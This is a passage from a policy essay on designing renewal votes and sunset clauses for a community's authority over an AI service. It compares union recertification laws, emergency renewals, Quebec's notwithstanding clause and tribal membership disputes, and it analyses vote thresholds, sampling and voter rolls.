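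The ruling affects the government's best evidence for renewal. The FBI reported 7,413 searches for Americans' data in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022, though up by about a third from 2024. Its director, Kash Patel, has told Congress that more than 99% of the bureau's searches follow the rules. If agents could use the filters without logging a search, those uses would be missing from both the search count and the compliance rate. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happened.

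Secrecy can be legitimate here, because a ruling might reveal how the agencies collect intelligence. But the government often publishes such rulings with the sensitive passages removed. In April Warner and Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate's intelligence committee, asked it to do so within 15 days, though both senators support the programme.

The publication deadline failed as a safeguard because the government could miss it and continue the surveillance. The community could make publication a condition of renewal. Unless members receive the record of rulings and refused requests 180 days before the term ends, the tellers could not sign a valid attestation. The council would then have a strong reason to publish.

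However, the operator could then end the council's authority by withholding the record. The tellers should receive their own copy every month, so that neither the operator nor the council can keep it from the members. Publishing individual requests would reveal which families were in mourning, so the public version should contain only the rulings and the totals, without exact figures for totals below five.

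An open record can still be misleading. If the booking form offers only forty days of mourning, nobody can ask for seven, and the record will accurately show no refused requests. A tester should use the service as an ordinary member would, and the form should include a box for requests it doesn't list.

### Counting the result and acting on it

In 1996 Hawaii asked its voters whether to hold a constitutional convention. About 163,900 voted yes, 160,200 voted no, and 45,200 left the question blank. The state's supreme court ruled that the blank ballots counted towards the total, so the yes votes made up only 44% and the proposal failed. A federal appeals court later let that result stand. Neither side could be sure until after the vote what it needed to win.

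The invented community has made the same mistake. Under its record, the adult members may renew "by majority vote". In January 2029 the council won 410 of 640 votes, a majority of those cast but only 41% of the 1,000 adults. Either reading is defensible, so whoever interpreted the phrase after the vote would decide whether the council stayed. The record should specify which majority is required and how to treat blank ballots and ties. The Nooksack tribe's dispute in Washington State illustrates why the council should also have no control over the membership roll.

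Officials can also accept the count and then do nothing. Iowa's voters approved a convention in 1920, but the legislature never called one. New York's voters approved one by a huge margin in 1886, but the governor and the legislature could not agree on how to choose the delegates, and it did not meet until 1894.

That convention amended the state's constitution so that a yes vote would lead to the election of delegates and a meeting without further decision by the legislature. Voters next approved a regular convention question in 1936, and the convention met in 1938. This is only one success, but the new rule removed the step that had caused the delay. In the community, a vote against the council likewise takes effect without further action.

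### Renewing alone

A sunset clause offers little protection if the incumbent can renew its own authority. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president can declare an emergency and use special powers that other laws provide. The emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice to continue it, so the person who holds the powers also decides whether to keep them.

Presidents have nearly always found it easy to renew national emergencies. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents of both parties have continued it for more than 45 years. More than 40 emergencies were in force by 2025, which shows that an annual end date has very little effect if the person holding the power can cancel it with a notice. The number does not show that most of the emergencies were unjustified, since many support economic sanctions that would probably have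 had wide support in Congress.

As a safeguard, each chamber of Congress is supposed to meet every six months to consider a vote on whether to end the emergency. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy group, wrote in The Atlantic in 2019 that Congress had not done this once in 40 years. The law sets no penalty for skipping the review, and the emergency continues without it.

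Ending an emergency has also become harder. The original act let the two chambers of Congress end one without the president, but after a Supreme Court decision in 1983, Congress changed the law so that the president could veto their resolution. In 2019 both chambers voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House's vote to override him, 248 to 181, fell short of two-thirds. Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency in 2023, a month before it was due to finish, but President Biden signed that resolution.

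Pennsylvania Governor Tom Wolf declared the state's opioid crisis a disaster in January 2018 and renewed the declaration by himself every 90 days. In May 2021 voters changed the state constitution so that a disaster declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Wolf asked for another extension that summer, legislative leaders declined, and the declaration ended in August. People were still dying of overdoses in large numbers, so this may have been the wrong decision. But the end date had no effect for more than three years because Wolf could renew the declaration alone, and it became a real limit only when renewal required the legislature's agreement.

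Canada lets the incumbent renew but tries to put an election first. Section 33 of its Charter of Rights, the notwithstanding clause, allows a legislature to keep a law in force even if it conflicts with certain rights. The protection ends after five years unless the legislature renews it. Since a legislature can normally sit for no more than five years, voters should have a chance to replace it in between. Quebec has used the clause more than any other province, and three of its best-known uses had different results:

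| Law protected by the clause | Election before renewal was due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| All existing Quebec laws, 1982 | 1985, government lost | The new government let the protection lapse |
| French-only rule for outdoor signs, 1988 | 1989, government won | The government replaced it with a milder law in 1993 |
| Ban on religious symbols for some public employees, 2019 | 2022, government won | The legislature renewed the protection in 2024 |

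The 1985 election shows that this safeguard can work. The sign law shows that a government may reconsider even after winning an election, as Quebec's did after a United Nations committee criticised the law. But voters in an election are judging many issues at once. In 2022 Quebec's governing party won 90 of 125 seats with 41% of the vote, and nobody can tell how many of its voters had the religious-symbols law in mind. Quebec has also renewed the clause several times in pension laws that attracted little attention.

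In the invented community, the council should have no power to renew itself, just as it should not sit as the board in Stanger's archive example. A council election would also be a poor substitute for the renewal vote, because members might re-elect a councillor who repaired the village well even though they disagree with the council about mourning. They need a separate vote on what the AI service should follow.

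### What others could extract from the council

Repeated renewals also give power to the people who decide them. In *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), the legal scholar Rebecca Kysar examined tax breaks that expire every few years. The companies that benefit have to lobby for each extension. Legislators can threaten to let a tax break end, even if they don't intend to, and collect campaign contributions from companies that want to keep it. They could do this far less often with a permanent law.

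The US tax credit for research spending fits this account. Congress created it in 1981 as a temporary measure and extended it more than a dozen times, sometimes after it had lapsed. But in 2015 Congress made it permanent and gave up the repeated chance to raise contributions. Temporary tax breaks also look cheaper in official budget forecasts, so legislators may like them for reasons unrelated to contributions.

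The invented community has no campaign contributions, but several people could still ask the council for something:

- The operator could offer to send friendly reminders to vote if the council promises to renew its contract.
- A teller could expect a good burial plot in return for being relaxed about a late attestation.
- A large family could offer its votes in exchange for a permanent exemption from kitchen duty.

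The council won by 410 votes to 230, so it would have lost if 91 of its supporters had changed sides. The 120 adults from seven-day families could decide a similar vote if they acted together and most had previously supported the council. They might demand that the council allow seven days of mourning. This is close to what a renewal vote is for, although it looks like the same kind of bargaining. The important difference is whether the concession is a public rule open to every household or a favour to people with useful votes.

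Votes are harder to buy if the council has to publish every exemption it grants, because other members can see that one family has stopped washing dishes. A secret ballot also helps, because the family cannot prove how it voted. Shorter terms would still lead to more of these bargains, since six-month terms would require 20 renewal votes over ten years, compared with five for two-year terms. The earlier estimate of the burden of each review should therefore include the favours people might seek.

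### An independent convener

Every safeguard above involves the tellers, who send out the notice, use the standard question, keep a copy of the record and count the votes. They could become the easiest people to capture, especially if the council appoints them. A rule that no councillor may be a teller would still allow a councillor's relatives to serve.

One solution is to choose the tellers by lot. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 adults are close relatives of councillors. If the community draws three tellers at random, there is about a 6% chance that relatives will be a majority. With seven tellers, the chance falls to about 1%. The community could also exclude relatives from the draw, but in a small place people would soon disagree about whether to exclude more distant relatives, such as cousins.

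Choosing tellers by lot makes capture less likely before the draw, but does not prevent threats or bribes afterwards. To reduce that risk, the community could draw the names only a few weeks before the tellers are needed and let any member watch the count. That would be too late for the tellers to send the notice, which has to go out 180 days before the end of the term. A neighbouring community's clerk could send it instead, using the standard text, and the tellers could take over in January. The clerk might be careless about another community's deadline, so the service should also display the date to every member.

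The council may then try to change the safeguards. If it expects to lose in January, it could call a meeting in October and persuade the 60 people present to move the voting window. Under the division of powers described earlier, changing the list of subjects or who may renew requires a vote of the members. The community should require the same vote for changes to the calendar, the standard question and the counting rule.

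Even a full vote to change the renewal rules can favor the incumbent if the change takes effect immediately. The US Constitution has a safeguard against a similar problem: under the Twenty-seventh Amendment, a change in congressional pay cannot take effect until after the next House election. The community could likewise delay any change to the renewal rules until after the next renewal vote. The council could still propose moving the vote to October, but it would first have to win the January vote.

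## Who must vote: evidence from unions that have to be recertified

Even when votes are counted honestly, someone must decide how many members have to take part. In the invented vote, 360 of the 1,000 adults did not vote. A rule can ignore them, count them as votes against the council, or void the vote because too few people took part. Wisconsin, Florida and Iowa have applied such rules to public-sector unions, and Wisconsin alone has held thousands of votes.

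These votes resemble the council's renewal more closely than reviews of state agencies do. A certified union is the only body that may bargain with an employer for a group of workers, known as a bargaining unit, and it represents even those who never joined. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, a union generally keeps this status indefinitely under federal law unless workers vote to remove it. In the three states, the status instead expires unless the workers vote to renew it.

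The comparison is still imperfect. An employer may gain when a union loses its status, and the employer helps run the process. A union also represents workers to their employer, while the council's rulings bind the members themselves.

### Wisconsin's yearly votes

Wisconsin's Act 10, which Governor Scott Walker signed in 2011, limited most public-sector unions to bargaining over base pay, with raises no higher than inflation. It stopped employers from deducting union dues automatically. It also required each union to win a recertification vote every year with yes votes from at least 51% of all the workers in the unit, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. Police and firefighters' unions are exempt.

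The Wisconsin Employment Relations Commission runs the votes. The union files a request and pays a fee by a fixed deadline, and the employer then has 10 days to list the workers it believes are eligible to vote. Workers have 20 days to vote by telephone or online, and either side has eight days to object to the result. A union that does not get enough votes loses its certification at once, or when its current contract ends if that is later. It can continue as an association, but the employer no longer has to negotiate with it.

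Two unions filed their requests an hour late in 2014 and lost their certification without a vote. In 2015 a county judge ruled that the commission had to hold the votes even if a union hadn't asked for one. The state's supreme court disagreed in 2018, holding that unions are expected to show an interest under the law and that the commission may set deadlines.

A filing requirement saves the cost of a vote when nobody wants to renew, but the commission never found out what the workers in those two units wanted. In the invented community, the tellers hold the vote whether or not the council asks, so the council's term cannot end just because its secretary forgot to ask.

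### How many unions lost their status

In the years with published figures, about 80% or more of the unions that held a vote were recertified, but by 2021 only a third of the unions that had ever held one were still certified.

The MacIver Institute's *100 Fewer Wisconsin School District Unions Seek Recertification Under Act 10* (2014) gives figures for two early rounds of recertification in the schools. *Democracy in the Workplace*, by Flanders and Tunney, gives totals for whole years. It was written for the Wisconsin Institute for Law & Liberty, a conservative group that has defended Act 10 in court. The commission publishes results for every unit in lists such as *Votes Cast as of Noon November 20, 2018, in Annual Certification Election* (2018) and the one for April 2026.

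| Votes | Unions voting | Fell short | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools, late 2013 | 408 | more than 80 | MacIver Institute |
| Schools, November 2014 | 305 | 25 | MacIver Institute |
| All of 2014 | 540 | 79 (14.6%) | Flanders and Tunney |
| Schools and state, November 2018 | 261 | 5 | the commission |
| All of 2018 | 369 | 8 (2.2%) | Flanders and Tunney |
| Towns, counties and colleges, April 2026 | 70 | 2 | the commission |

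The small disagreements come mostly from early tallies. MacIver first reported over 70 defeats in 2013, and the Wisconsin Radio Network reported about 20 in November 2014. The yearly totals are higher because they include the April votes.

The larger puzzle disappears once the unions that stopped voting enter the count. The Wisconsin Policy Forum's *State Drop in Unions Among Nation's Largest* (2022) followed 983 unions that held at least one vote between November 2011 and the end of 2021. Of these, 318 renewed in 2021. About 328 had fallen short at their latest vote, and about 337 had won their latest vote and then stopped seeking another. (Wisconsin Public Radio reported that 318 of the 983 "passed", which confuses passing a vote with still being certified ten years later.)

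Unions that never sought a vote are missing from all these figures, and there seems to be no full count of them. About 212 school unions met the first deadline in 2011, according to the Daily Herald's *Scores of Wis. school unions try to recertify*, but it was unclear how many had missed it. According to WPR's *Teachers Unions To Begin Voting On Union Recertification*, all 424 school districts had union contracts before Act 10, but only 60% of the teachers' units held votes in 2013. Some of the others still had contracts or lawsuits that postponed the requirement.

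Foy (2025), in *Selection and Performance in Teachers' Unions*, found that about half of the state's 400 local teachers' unions eventually lost their certification, although the great majority of votes held ended in renewal. Other workers' unions did worse. Of the 148 county employees' unions that had ever held a vote, five renewed in 2021.

### Losing without opponents

Most of the unions that fell short won a majority of the votes cast but not the required 51% of eligible workers. In November 2018, the five defeated units had 360 eligible workers, of whom 153 voted yes and seven voted no. Hillsboro's teachers voted 11 to 0, but 53 were eligible. In Fall River, exactly half of the 42 teachers voted yes. None of the 261 units had more no votes than yes votes.

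In April 2026, 37 people voted no across all 70 units. One of the two defeated units, in the city of Schofield, had four workers, and two of them voted yes. The other, in the town of Bennett, had two workers, and neither voted. The commission's results for April 2025 show that both workers then in the unit voted yes.

Flanders and Tunney object to reading these results as support for the unions. They argue that a worker who wants the union gone has no reason to vote no, with "a union representative breathing down your neck", when not voting has the same effect. This is a fair point, so the small number of no votes is weak evidence of how many workers opposed the unions.

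However, the data suggest that many absentees were not opponents. About 15% of the unions that lost certification tried again later, and 93% of those succeeded, with more than 73% of all the workers voting yes. Turnout in their earlier defeats had averaged 26%, compared with 38% in units that never tried again. The unions that tried again had presumably checked that they could win, so the other 85% may have had less support.

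Regaining certification also gets harder with time, because a lapse can weaken the union that would have to win it back. Foy found suggestive evidence that union membership fell by about 30% in districts that lost certification, compared with districts that kept it.

A well-organised union can easily win recertification. In November 2018, 2,605 of Madison's 2,883 teachers voted (90%), and 2,583 of those voted yes (99%). Doug Keillor, the union's director, regarded the yearly votes as an attempt to break unions, but said in Urban Milwaukee's *Act 10 Caused Big Decline in Unions* that his union had used them as an opportunity to organise. The same union represented the city's 600 substitute teachers, who voted 316 to 3 in favour. Nearly half of them did not vote, however, and the unit passed with only ten votes to spare. Substitutes are presumably harder to reach because they don't work in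 the same building every day.

Some unions seem to have lapsed by choice rather than from lack of organisation. Christina Brey of the state's largest teachers' union told WPR that some local unions preferred to work with parents on school issues instead of "jumping through hoops". Certification had become less valuable because it only let a union negotiate raises up to inflation. If the council could decide only the fast-day menu, its supporters might not bother to renew it either.

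Act 10 is still in force, but may not be for much longer. A county judge ruled against it in December 2024 because it lets police officers and firefighters keep rights that prison officers and conservation wardens lost. He suspended his ruling, and an appeals court reversed it 2–1 on 29 July 2026 (Urban Milwaukee, *Appeals Court Upholds Act 10, Likely Sending Case to WI Supreme Court*, 2026). On 11 November the state's supreme court agreed to hear the case. Democrats, who want to restore bargaining rights, take control of the legislature in January 2027 and may act first, according to FOX6's *Wisconsin Act 10 faces double threat from Supreme Court, legislature* (2026). The lawsuit is about who is exempt, so it may not settle whether a yearly vote is a fair requirement.

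### Florida and Iowa

Florida's 2023 law, SB 256, requires a yearly vote only if fewer than 60% of a unit's workers are dues-paying union members. It also stopped employers from deducting dues from pay, which made 60% harder to reach. Police and firefighters' unions are exempt too.

*From "Right-to-Work" to "No-Right-to-Exist"* (2026), an article in a labour journal, followed 235 units in Florida's schools, colleges and universities. By April 2025, 32 of them had lost their certification because they had not collected enough signed cards to get an election. Unions had won every election that took place. About three-quarters of the remaining units had membership below 60% and had kept their certification by winning elections, usually on a low turnout.

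| Workers in the unit | Units | Lost certification |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers, full-time faculty and graduate assistants | 100 | 0 |
| Other school staff | 103 | 6 |
| Other college and university staff | 24 | 18 |
| Adjuncts (part-time college teachers) | 8 | 8 |

The adjuncts' units had covered 8,435 people. Even before the law, they had far fewer paying members than the full-time faculty's units, so weak support may be part of the explanation. But results also differed among staff who do similar jobs. School support staff whose unions belonged to the Florida Education Association, the main teachers' federation, kept every unit. College staff, who mostly belonged to other unions, lost three-quarters of theirs. The article's explanation is that full-time teachers have money and organisers, which they may share with weaker units in the same federation.

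Evidence from the two states shows fairly clearly that expiry removed more groups that could not or did not organise a vote than groups whose members voted against them. In Florida, 32 education units were removed for the first reason and none for the second. In Wisconsin, unions that stopped filing after a win slightly outnumber those that fell short in a vote, even without counting the ones that never filed, and in the rounds described above no union fell short because most voters opposed it. The weak point in this evidence is that the records cannot distinguish a union without organisers from one that nobody wanted enough to organise for.

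Florida has since raised its requirements for recertification through SB 1296, which Governor Ron DeSantis signed on 1 May 2026 and which took effect on 1 July. *From "Right-to-Work" to "No-Right-to-Exist"* appeared while the bill was still before the state senate, and describes it as requiring yes votes from half of the unit. The version that passed instead requires at least half of the unit to take part and at least half of those who take part to vote yes, according to the Florida Senate's *2026 Summary of Legislation Passed* (2026). It also lets either side insist on a postal ballot, with a prepaid return envelope if the legislature provides the money, which might make the required turnout easier to reach.

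Iowa's rule, adopted in 2017, is closer to Wisconsin's. A union needs yes votes from more than half of all eligible voters, and as in Wisconsin, the employer supplies the list of voters. The Iowa Public Employment Relations Board's *Retention and Recertification Election UNOFFICIAL Results* (2019) lists the number of yes votes required beside each result. At Center Point-Urbana, 113 of 114 teachers voted yes, and the union needed 58. Chariton's school support staff needed 45 yes votes from 88 eligible voters and got 51. Nobody voted no, but the union would still have lost its certification with seven fewer yes votes.

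### What the laws were for

Supporters describe the laws as a way to secure consent. Barnes & Thornburg cite research that 93% of union members never voted for the union that represents them, because the union was already there when they took the job. This resembles Jefferson's complaint about laws made by people now dead. Jenna Persons-Mulicka, who sponsored the Florida house's version of SB 1296, said the law would not end unions, and that unions "will end themselves when they lose their way". Flanders and Tunney call the result in Wisconsin a trimming of the fat.

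Critics think the laws were written to weaken unions. *From "Right-to-Work" to "No-Right-to-Exist"* traces SB 256 to a model bill from the Freedom Foundation, a group that campaigns against public-sector unions. Before Wisconsin's 2013 votes, one local union leader compared the state's idea of a fair election to communist China's.

The exemptions are the best evidence for the critics. A new police officer inherits a union just as a new teacher does, so a law concerned only with consent would cover both. At the signing, DeSantis complained that teachers' unions spend dues on partisan politics and contrasted them with police unions. According to WLRN's *Union-restricting measure crosses finish line, gets DeSantis signature* (2026), the exempt unions tend to support Republican causes. Both laws also came with restrictions on dues, which are unrelated to whether workers had a recent vote.

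But a law that its sponsors meant to hurt unions can still do some good. An earlier Florida law, from 2018, required a vote only for teachers' unions with fewer than half of the workers as members. Nearly all of the unions below that line recruited enough teachers to avoid the vote, and the Florida Education Association grew by 12.6% between 2016 and 2020. After SB 256 raised the line to 60% and ended payroll deduction, the association's share of paying members fell by 15% in a year. The milder law made unions talk to the people they represented, which is roughly what a sunset clause should make the council do.

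It also isn't obvious that the public suffered when unions lapsed. Flanders and Tunney found no significant difference in test scores between Wisconsin districts that lost their teachers' union and those that kept it. Foy used more years of data and found that scores rose by about 7% of a standard deviation within five years of a district losing its union. The effect on scores may matter to parents, but it doesn't show whether the teachers still wanted the union.

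A high threshold helps anyone who prefers the fallback. In the invented community, the council's opponents could demand a threshold of 51% of all adults in the name of consent, because they know that 400 people never vote on anything. The community should therefore settle the threshold as early as it settles the ballot wording.

### Thresholds in a community of 1,000

Suppose 600 of the 1,000 adults vote, and 480 of them (80%) vote to keep the council. The council still loses, because Wisconsin's rule requires 510 yes votes. The table applies three rules to this result and some others.

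| Yes | No | Majority of votes cast | Wisconsin: 510 yes votes | Florida since 2026: 500 voters and a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | 120 | passes | fails | passes |
| 450 | 60 | passes | fails | passes |
| 450 | 0 | passes | fails | fails |
| 410 | 230 | passes | fails | passes |
| 260 | 240 | passes | fails | passes |
| 30 | 20 | passes | fails | fails |

Between the second row and the third, 60 opponents stay home, and the council then loses under Florida's rule. Opponents who expect to be outvoted should therefore boycott the vote whenever they think fewer than 500 supporters will turn up. If they all do, the council needs 500 yes votes to survive, which is what the critics had feared the bill would require. Under this rule, a council can also win renewal with a vote of 260 to 240 and lose it with a vote of 450 to 0.

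Wisconsin's rule gives opponents no reason to boycott, since staying home has the same effect as voting no. But it also makes the ballot less secret. Of the Madison teachers who voted in 2018, 99% voted yes, so anyone who knew who had voted also knew almost exactly who had supported the union. During the 2015 vote, the union asked the commission for the names of those who had voted so that its volunteers could telephone everyone else. The commission refused to release them until voting was over because they might expose people to pressure. In a village, people can see who walks to the hall. A member who stayed home to oppose the council quietly would be easy to identify, and one who was merely ill could be mistaken for an opponent.

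When the required share is based on all eligible voters, who is on the voter list can also decide the result. In November 2015, Milwaukee's substitute teachers cast 218 yes votes out of 428 names on the final list. The union lost because this was 50.93%, just short of the required 51%. With one fewer name on the list, it would have had 51.05% and won. The union argued that two people on the list had said they would not be working that year, but the commission kept them because neither had resigned in writing. It refused to consider another name because the evidence arrived after the eight-day limit.

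The law firm Boardman Clark described the case in *WERC Recertification Decision Shows Every Person Counts* (2016), and advised school districts to draw up their lists carefully. Districts are the employers, so one side of the negotiation writes the list that decides whether the other side survives. In the invented community, suppose 60 of the 1,000 people on the roll have moved away. The council would still need 510 yes votes, now from 940 people, which is 54%. Under a simple majority the 60 missing people would make no difference. (Who belongs on the roll in the first place can be a much harder dispute.)

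The simple majority has the opposite fault, because it would renew the council even if only 50 adults voted, 30 to 20. It can also go against what most adults want when one side is more likely to vote. If half of the council's 600 supporters vote and 320 of its 400 opponents do, the council loses by 320 to 300.

A modest minimum number of yes votes avoids the worst problems of both rules. The record could require a majority of the votes cast and at least 300 yes votes. The first four results in the table would then pass and the last two would fail. Opponents could not gain by staying at home, since their absence would not reduce the number of yes votes. The 150 close relatives of councillors could not carry the vote by themselves. The figure of 300 is arbitrary, and a community that struggles to get people to vote might choose 200.

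### Asking a sample instead

In the invented vote of 410 to 230, nobody knows what the other 360 adults think, so the council's support in the whole community could be anywhere from 41% to 77%. A bigger campaign might get some of them to vote, but the unions' experience suggests that the result would mostly reflect who has organisers.

The tellers could instead draw 200 names at random and visit each person with a ballot box, which is much easier to do properly than visiting all 1,000. Suppose 180 of them answer and split much as the voters did, 115 in favour and 65 against. Even if the 20 who did not answer all oppose the council, 57.5% of the sample supports it. A random sample of 200 from 1,000 people is usually within about six percentage points of the true figure, so the council very probably has the support of a majority of the whole community. The full vote could not show this, even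 though more than three times as many people took part.

The benefit depends on getting nearly everyone in the sample to answer. If only 128 of the 200 did, the same share as in the full vote, the tellers would still be uncertain about the silent members and would have sampling error as well. A sample is also unreliable in close contests. If 52% of the community supports the council, a sample of 200 would show a majority only about seven times in ten.

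Sampling also raises political objections. The other 800 adults would have no vote, and they might reasonably feel cheated if the result went against them. Each person in the sample would count for five members, so bribing or threatening one of them would have more effect. Drawing the sample late would help, as it does in choosing the tellers, and the tellers should keep the names private. A typical sample would include about 24 of the 120 adults from seven-day families, so the draw would not shut them out, but it would give them no more influence than they have now.

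A citizens' panel is a smaller group, also chosen by lot, that meets for several days before it decides. Perhaps 25 members would hear from the councillors and their critics and go through the requests that the service turned down. A member might ask whether mourning had always lasted forty days. The panel's great advantage is that its members can examine the issue before deciding, whereas a ballot or a sample collects whatever opinions people already have, including opinions formed by looking at the rotas.

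A panel of 25 people, however, is too small to replace the community's vote. Even if 60% of the adults support the council, there is about a 15% chance that its supporters will be a minority on the panel when it first meets. There is also about a 4% chance that the panel will include nobody from a seven-day family, though the community could prevent that by reserving seats. And if the panel changes its mind after three days of evidence, it no longer represents the 975 people who did not hear that evidence. They have not agreed to the panel's new position, though they may find its reasons persuasive.

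The panel is therefore more useful before the vote than in place of it. It could meet in the autumn and write two pages for every member to read, and all the adults would then vote in January. If the council won a majority of the votes but got fewer than 300 yes votes, the lapse would not be automatic. The tellers would visit a random sample in February to ask a further question, while there was still time to send an attestation before 1 March.

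In a small group, the tellers could ask everyone who didn't vote instead of a sample. In April 2025, the highway workers of Outagamie County, Wisconsin, voted 28 to 0 to keep their union, but 28 votes were not enough in a unit of 74 workers. Tellers could have asked the other 46 by telephone.

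## Recognising authorities that do not rest on votes

Elders, clergy and hereditary chiefs hold office by age, ordination or descent, often for life. If a developer will follow them only if the members renew the arrangement every two years, it is imposing its own idea of what makes an authority legitimate.

A renewal vote also puts the members above the elders on the subject in question, whichever way they vote, because they can end the AI's deference. A ballot may even override a check that the community already had. The Cayuga Nation, one of the six nations of the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) Confederacy, follows an unwritten law, the Great Law of Peace. According to its traditional leaders, this law lets the clan mothers appoint and remove members of the nation's council. *Cayuga Nation v. Bernhardt* (2019), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, recounts that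 a rival faction polled citizens by mail on the leadership in 2016, and that the traditional leaders told citizens this "is not the way of our people". The clan mothers had already tried to remove the faction's leaders, so the traditional leaders were not objecting in order to keep them in office.

### Whether the clause affects only the AI

The obvious reply is that the clause limits what the AI does and doesn't change the elders' standing. Suppose the nine councillors in the invented community were elders whom the heads of its families choose for life. After the service's deference lapsed, they could still give rulings, and the service could still tell anyone who asked that the elders say forty days. A household could have the service apply the elders' rulings to its own rota indefinitely. The lapse would only stop the service from applying those rulings to people who had not asked for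 them.

This reply answers much of the objection, but not all of it. Some traditions hold that an authority binds everyone born into the group, and letting each household choose is itself an outsider's idea. The reply also assumes that nobody else will treat the AI's record as a guide to who is in charge.

That assumption failed for the Cayuga. The Bureau of Indian Affairs, part of the US Interior Department, needs to know whom to sign contracts with. In 2016 it recognised a council led by Clint Halftown, officially only for certain contracts. But other institutions had relied on the bureau's recognition for years. The Department of Homeland Security wrote in 2008 that it would rely on the bureau to tell it whom to contact, according to the Interior Board of Indian Appeals' *Cayuga Indian Nation of New York v. Eastern Regional Director* (2014). A federal appeals court later held that the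 bureau's recognition was enough for a leader to sue in the nation's name. By November 2019, according to *Interior official says Halftown is Cayuga leader for all purposes* (2019), Halftown was citing a letter from an Interior official as proof that the recognition held "for all purposes".

The consequences went beyond contracts. According to WSKG's *Evictions And Leadership Disputes In The Cayuga Nation*, all federal funds for the nation go through Halftown, who used housing money to help buy 19 homes. In February 2020 he had the nation's police tear down several buildings, including a daycare centre. His government later sent eviction notices to about 14 households, including at least one opponent's. It says the tenants refuse to pay rent and owe about $700,000.

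The same could happen with the AI service. If the school, the clinic and the burial-ground keeper all use its record to decide whom to deal with, a lapse will weaken the elders' standing with all of them. The reply is therefore fairly strong while the AI is one adviser among several, but much weaker once other institutions depend on it. Stating in the record that it covers only the service's own bookings would help a little, but the Cayuga recognition had a similar limit.

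However, deference without an end date also interferes, by strengthening whichever elders the developer happened to list first. A developer that wants to interfere less should start by asking how the community confirms and removes its leaders, and have the service follow that process if there is one.

### Renewal by an outsider

The developer could also avoid a ballot by judging for itself how well the authority does its work. Australia does this with native title representative bodies, which help Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people claim and use rights to their traditional land. Under section 203AD of the Native Title Act, the minister may recognise a body for between one and six years. To be recognised again, an existing body must be performing its functions satisfactorily and be able to continue doing so.

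In 2015 the Minister for Indigenous Affairs invited all nine existing bodies to apply again and renewed all nine, according to the minister's *Explanatory Statement* (2015). The *Explanatory Statements* of 2016 and 2018 cover seven and six bodies, all of them successful, which brings the total to 22 renewals out of 22. The Kimberley Land Council has held its position since 1998, according to its *KLC Re-recognised as Native Title Representative Body for the Kimberley* (2023). The government renewed it again in May 2026.

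Yet only six of the nine bodies remain on the map in the National Indigenous Australians Agency's *Recognition of Native Title Representative Bodies*. The bodies for the South West, the Goldfields and the Torres Strait are gone, although none of them failed in any of these three rounds. The minister did not explain why in the statements. As with Wisconsin's unions, a renewal rate that counts only applicants can leave out a good deal of change.

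In all three early rounds, the minister consulted only the bodies themselves and government officials, not the people the bodies serve. By 2023 officials were advertising in newspapers and on local radio for submissions about the Cape York body, according to the Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2023). Residents could comment again in the 2026 round. The agency does not publish submissions, but it shows each one to the body concerned, which may reply. Showing them to the incumbent is fair to it, but may discourage comments from people who depend on it for legal help. The minister also invited only the incumbents to apply for these regions, so residents could not compare them with a rival.

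This system suits bodies that provide a legal service, because a minister can check whether they handle claims competently. A developer cannot similarly check whether elders are right about mourning, so "satisfactory" would come to mean "agrees with the developer", which is a worse imposition than a ballot. The flexible term is more useful, because a community could give a disputed authority one year and a settled one six.

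### Who counts as a member

Any process that involves the members depends on a list of who they are. The Nooksack, a tribe of roughly 2,000 people in Washington State, have an elected council of eight that also decides who stays on the tribal roll. In February 2013 the council resolved to notify about 306 people that it intended to remove them, according to the Nooksack Indian Tribe's *Response in Opposition to Federal Defendants' Cross-Motion to Dismiss* (2017). Two of them sat on the council. The council held that officials had enrolled these families by mistake decades earlier. The families say they can prove their descent and that officials refuse to look at the documents.

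The dispute over the roll then became a dispute over who could vote. Several councillors' terms were due to end on 24 March 2016. Two days earlier, the tribe's appeals court ruled that people facing removal could vote for as long as they were enrolled. The council postponed the election, and the councillors whose terms had ended stayed in office. The chairman, Robert Kelly, cited threats of violence, while federal lawyers said that the council wanted to finish the removals first. According to *Nooksack Indian Tribe v. Zinke* (2017), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, the council then dismissed the tribe's chief judge, appointed its own members as a new supreme court, and in November removed 289 people from the roll. Federal lawyers said that the hearings were telephone calls of ten minutes at most.

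In a letter of 17 October 2016, Lawrence Roberts (2016), a senior Interior Department official, told the council that the department would not recognise anything the council had done since 24 March, because it no longer had the five properly elected members its rules required. In December, Roberts also rejected an election the council was holding, because the people it had removed could not vote. Federal and state authorities withheld millions of dollars.

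In August 2017 the council agreed to hold an election open to everyone on the roll as of March 2016. Candidates who favoured the removals won. The removed families alleged ballot-stuffing, but the Associated Press (2018) reported that the Bureau of Indian Affairs found no evidence of it. The department recognised the council on 9 March 2018. Six days later the council reaffirmed the removals, according to Kelly's *Notice of Involuntary Disenrollment* (2018). By late 2024 the tribe was preparing to evict seven families from their homes on tribal land, according to Axios' *Nooksack evictions set to begin after Thanksgiving* (2024).

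Using the old roll made the vote fairer, but it could not protect about 300 people from a majority that wanted them gone. The 120 adults from seven-day families could likewise lose a fair vote.

In a closer contest, who is on the roll could decide the result. Suppose 640 members vote and the council loses by 330 to 310, and that the 77 voters from seven-day families vote 60 to 17 against the council. If the council had struck those families off the roll before the vote, it would have won by 293 to 270.

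The tellers should therefore start with the roll from the beginning of the term. Anyone the council has removed since then should keep a vote until a body outside its control has upheld the removal. People who have since come of age or moved in need a vote too, but a council could use new enrolments to add its friends. The tellers could put disputed ballots in a separate box and count them last. If the result is the same with and without them, nobody has to resolve the membership dispute before the deadline.

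The service would need a dated copy of the roll and should reject an attestation based on a different version. It also has its own membership list, because someone decides who can log in. If the operator closed the accounts of people whom the council had removed, those people might never receive notice of the vote.

The council can reasonably object that a people must be able to decide who belongs to it in order to govern itself. The rule about the roll still lets the council decide membership for its own purposes. But during a dispute, the service would not let the council choose the people who decide whether the service keeps following the council.

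### When two bodies both claim renewal

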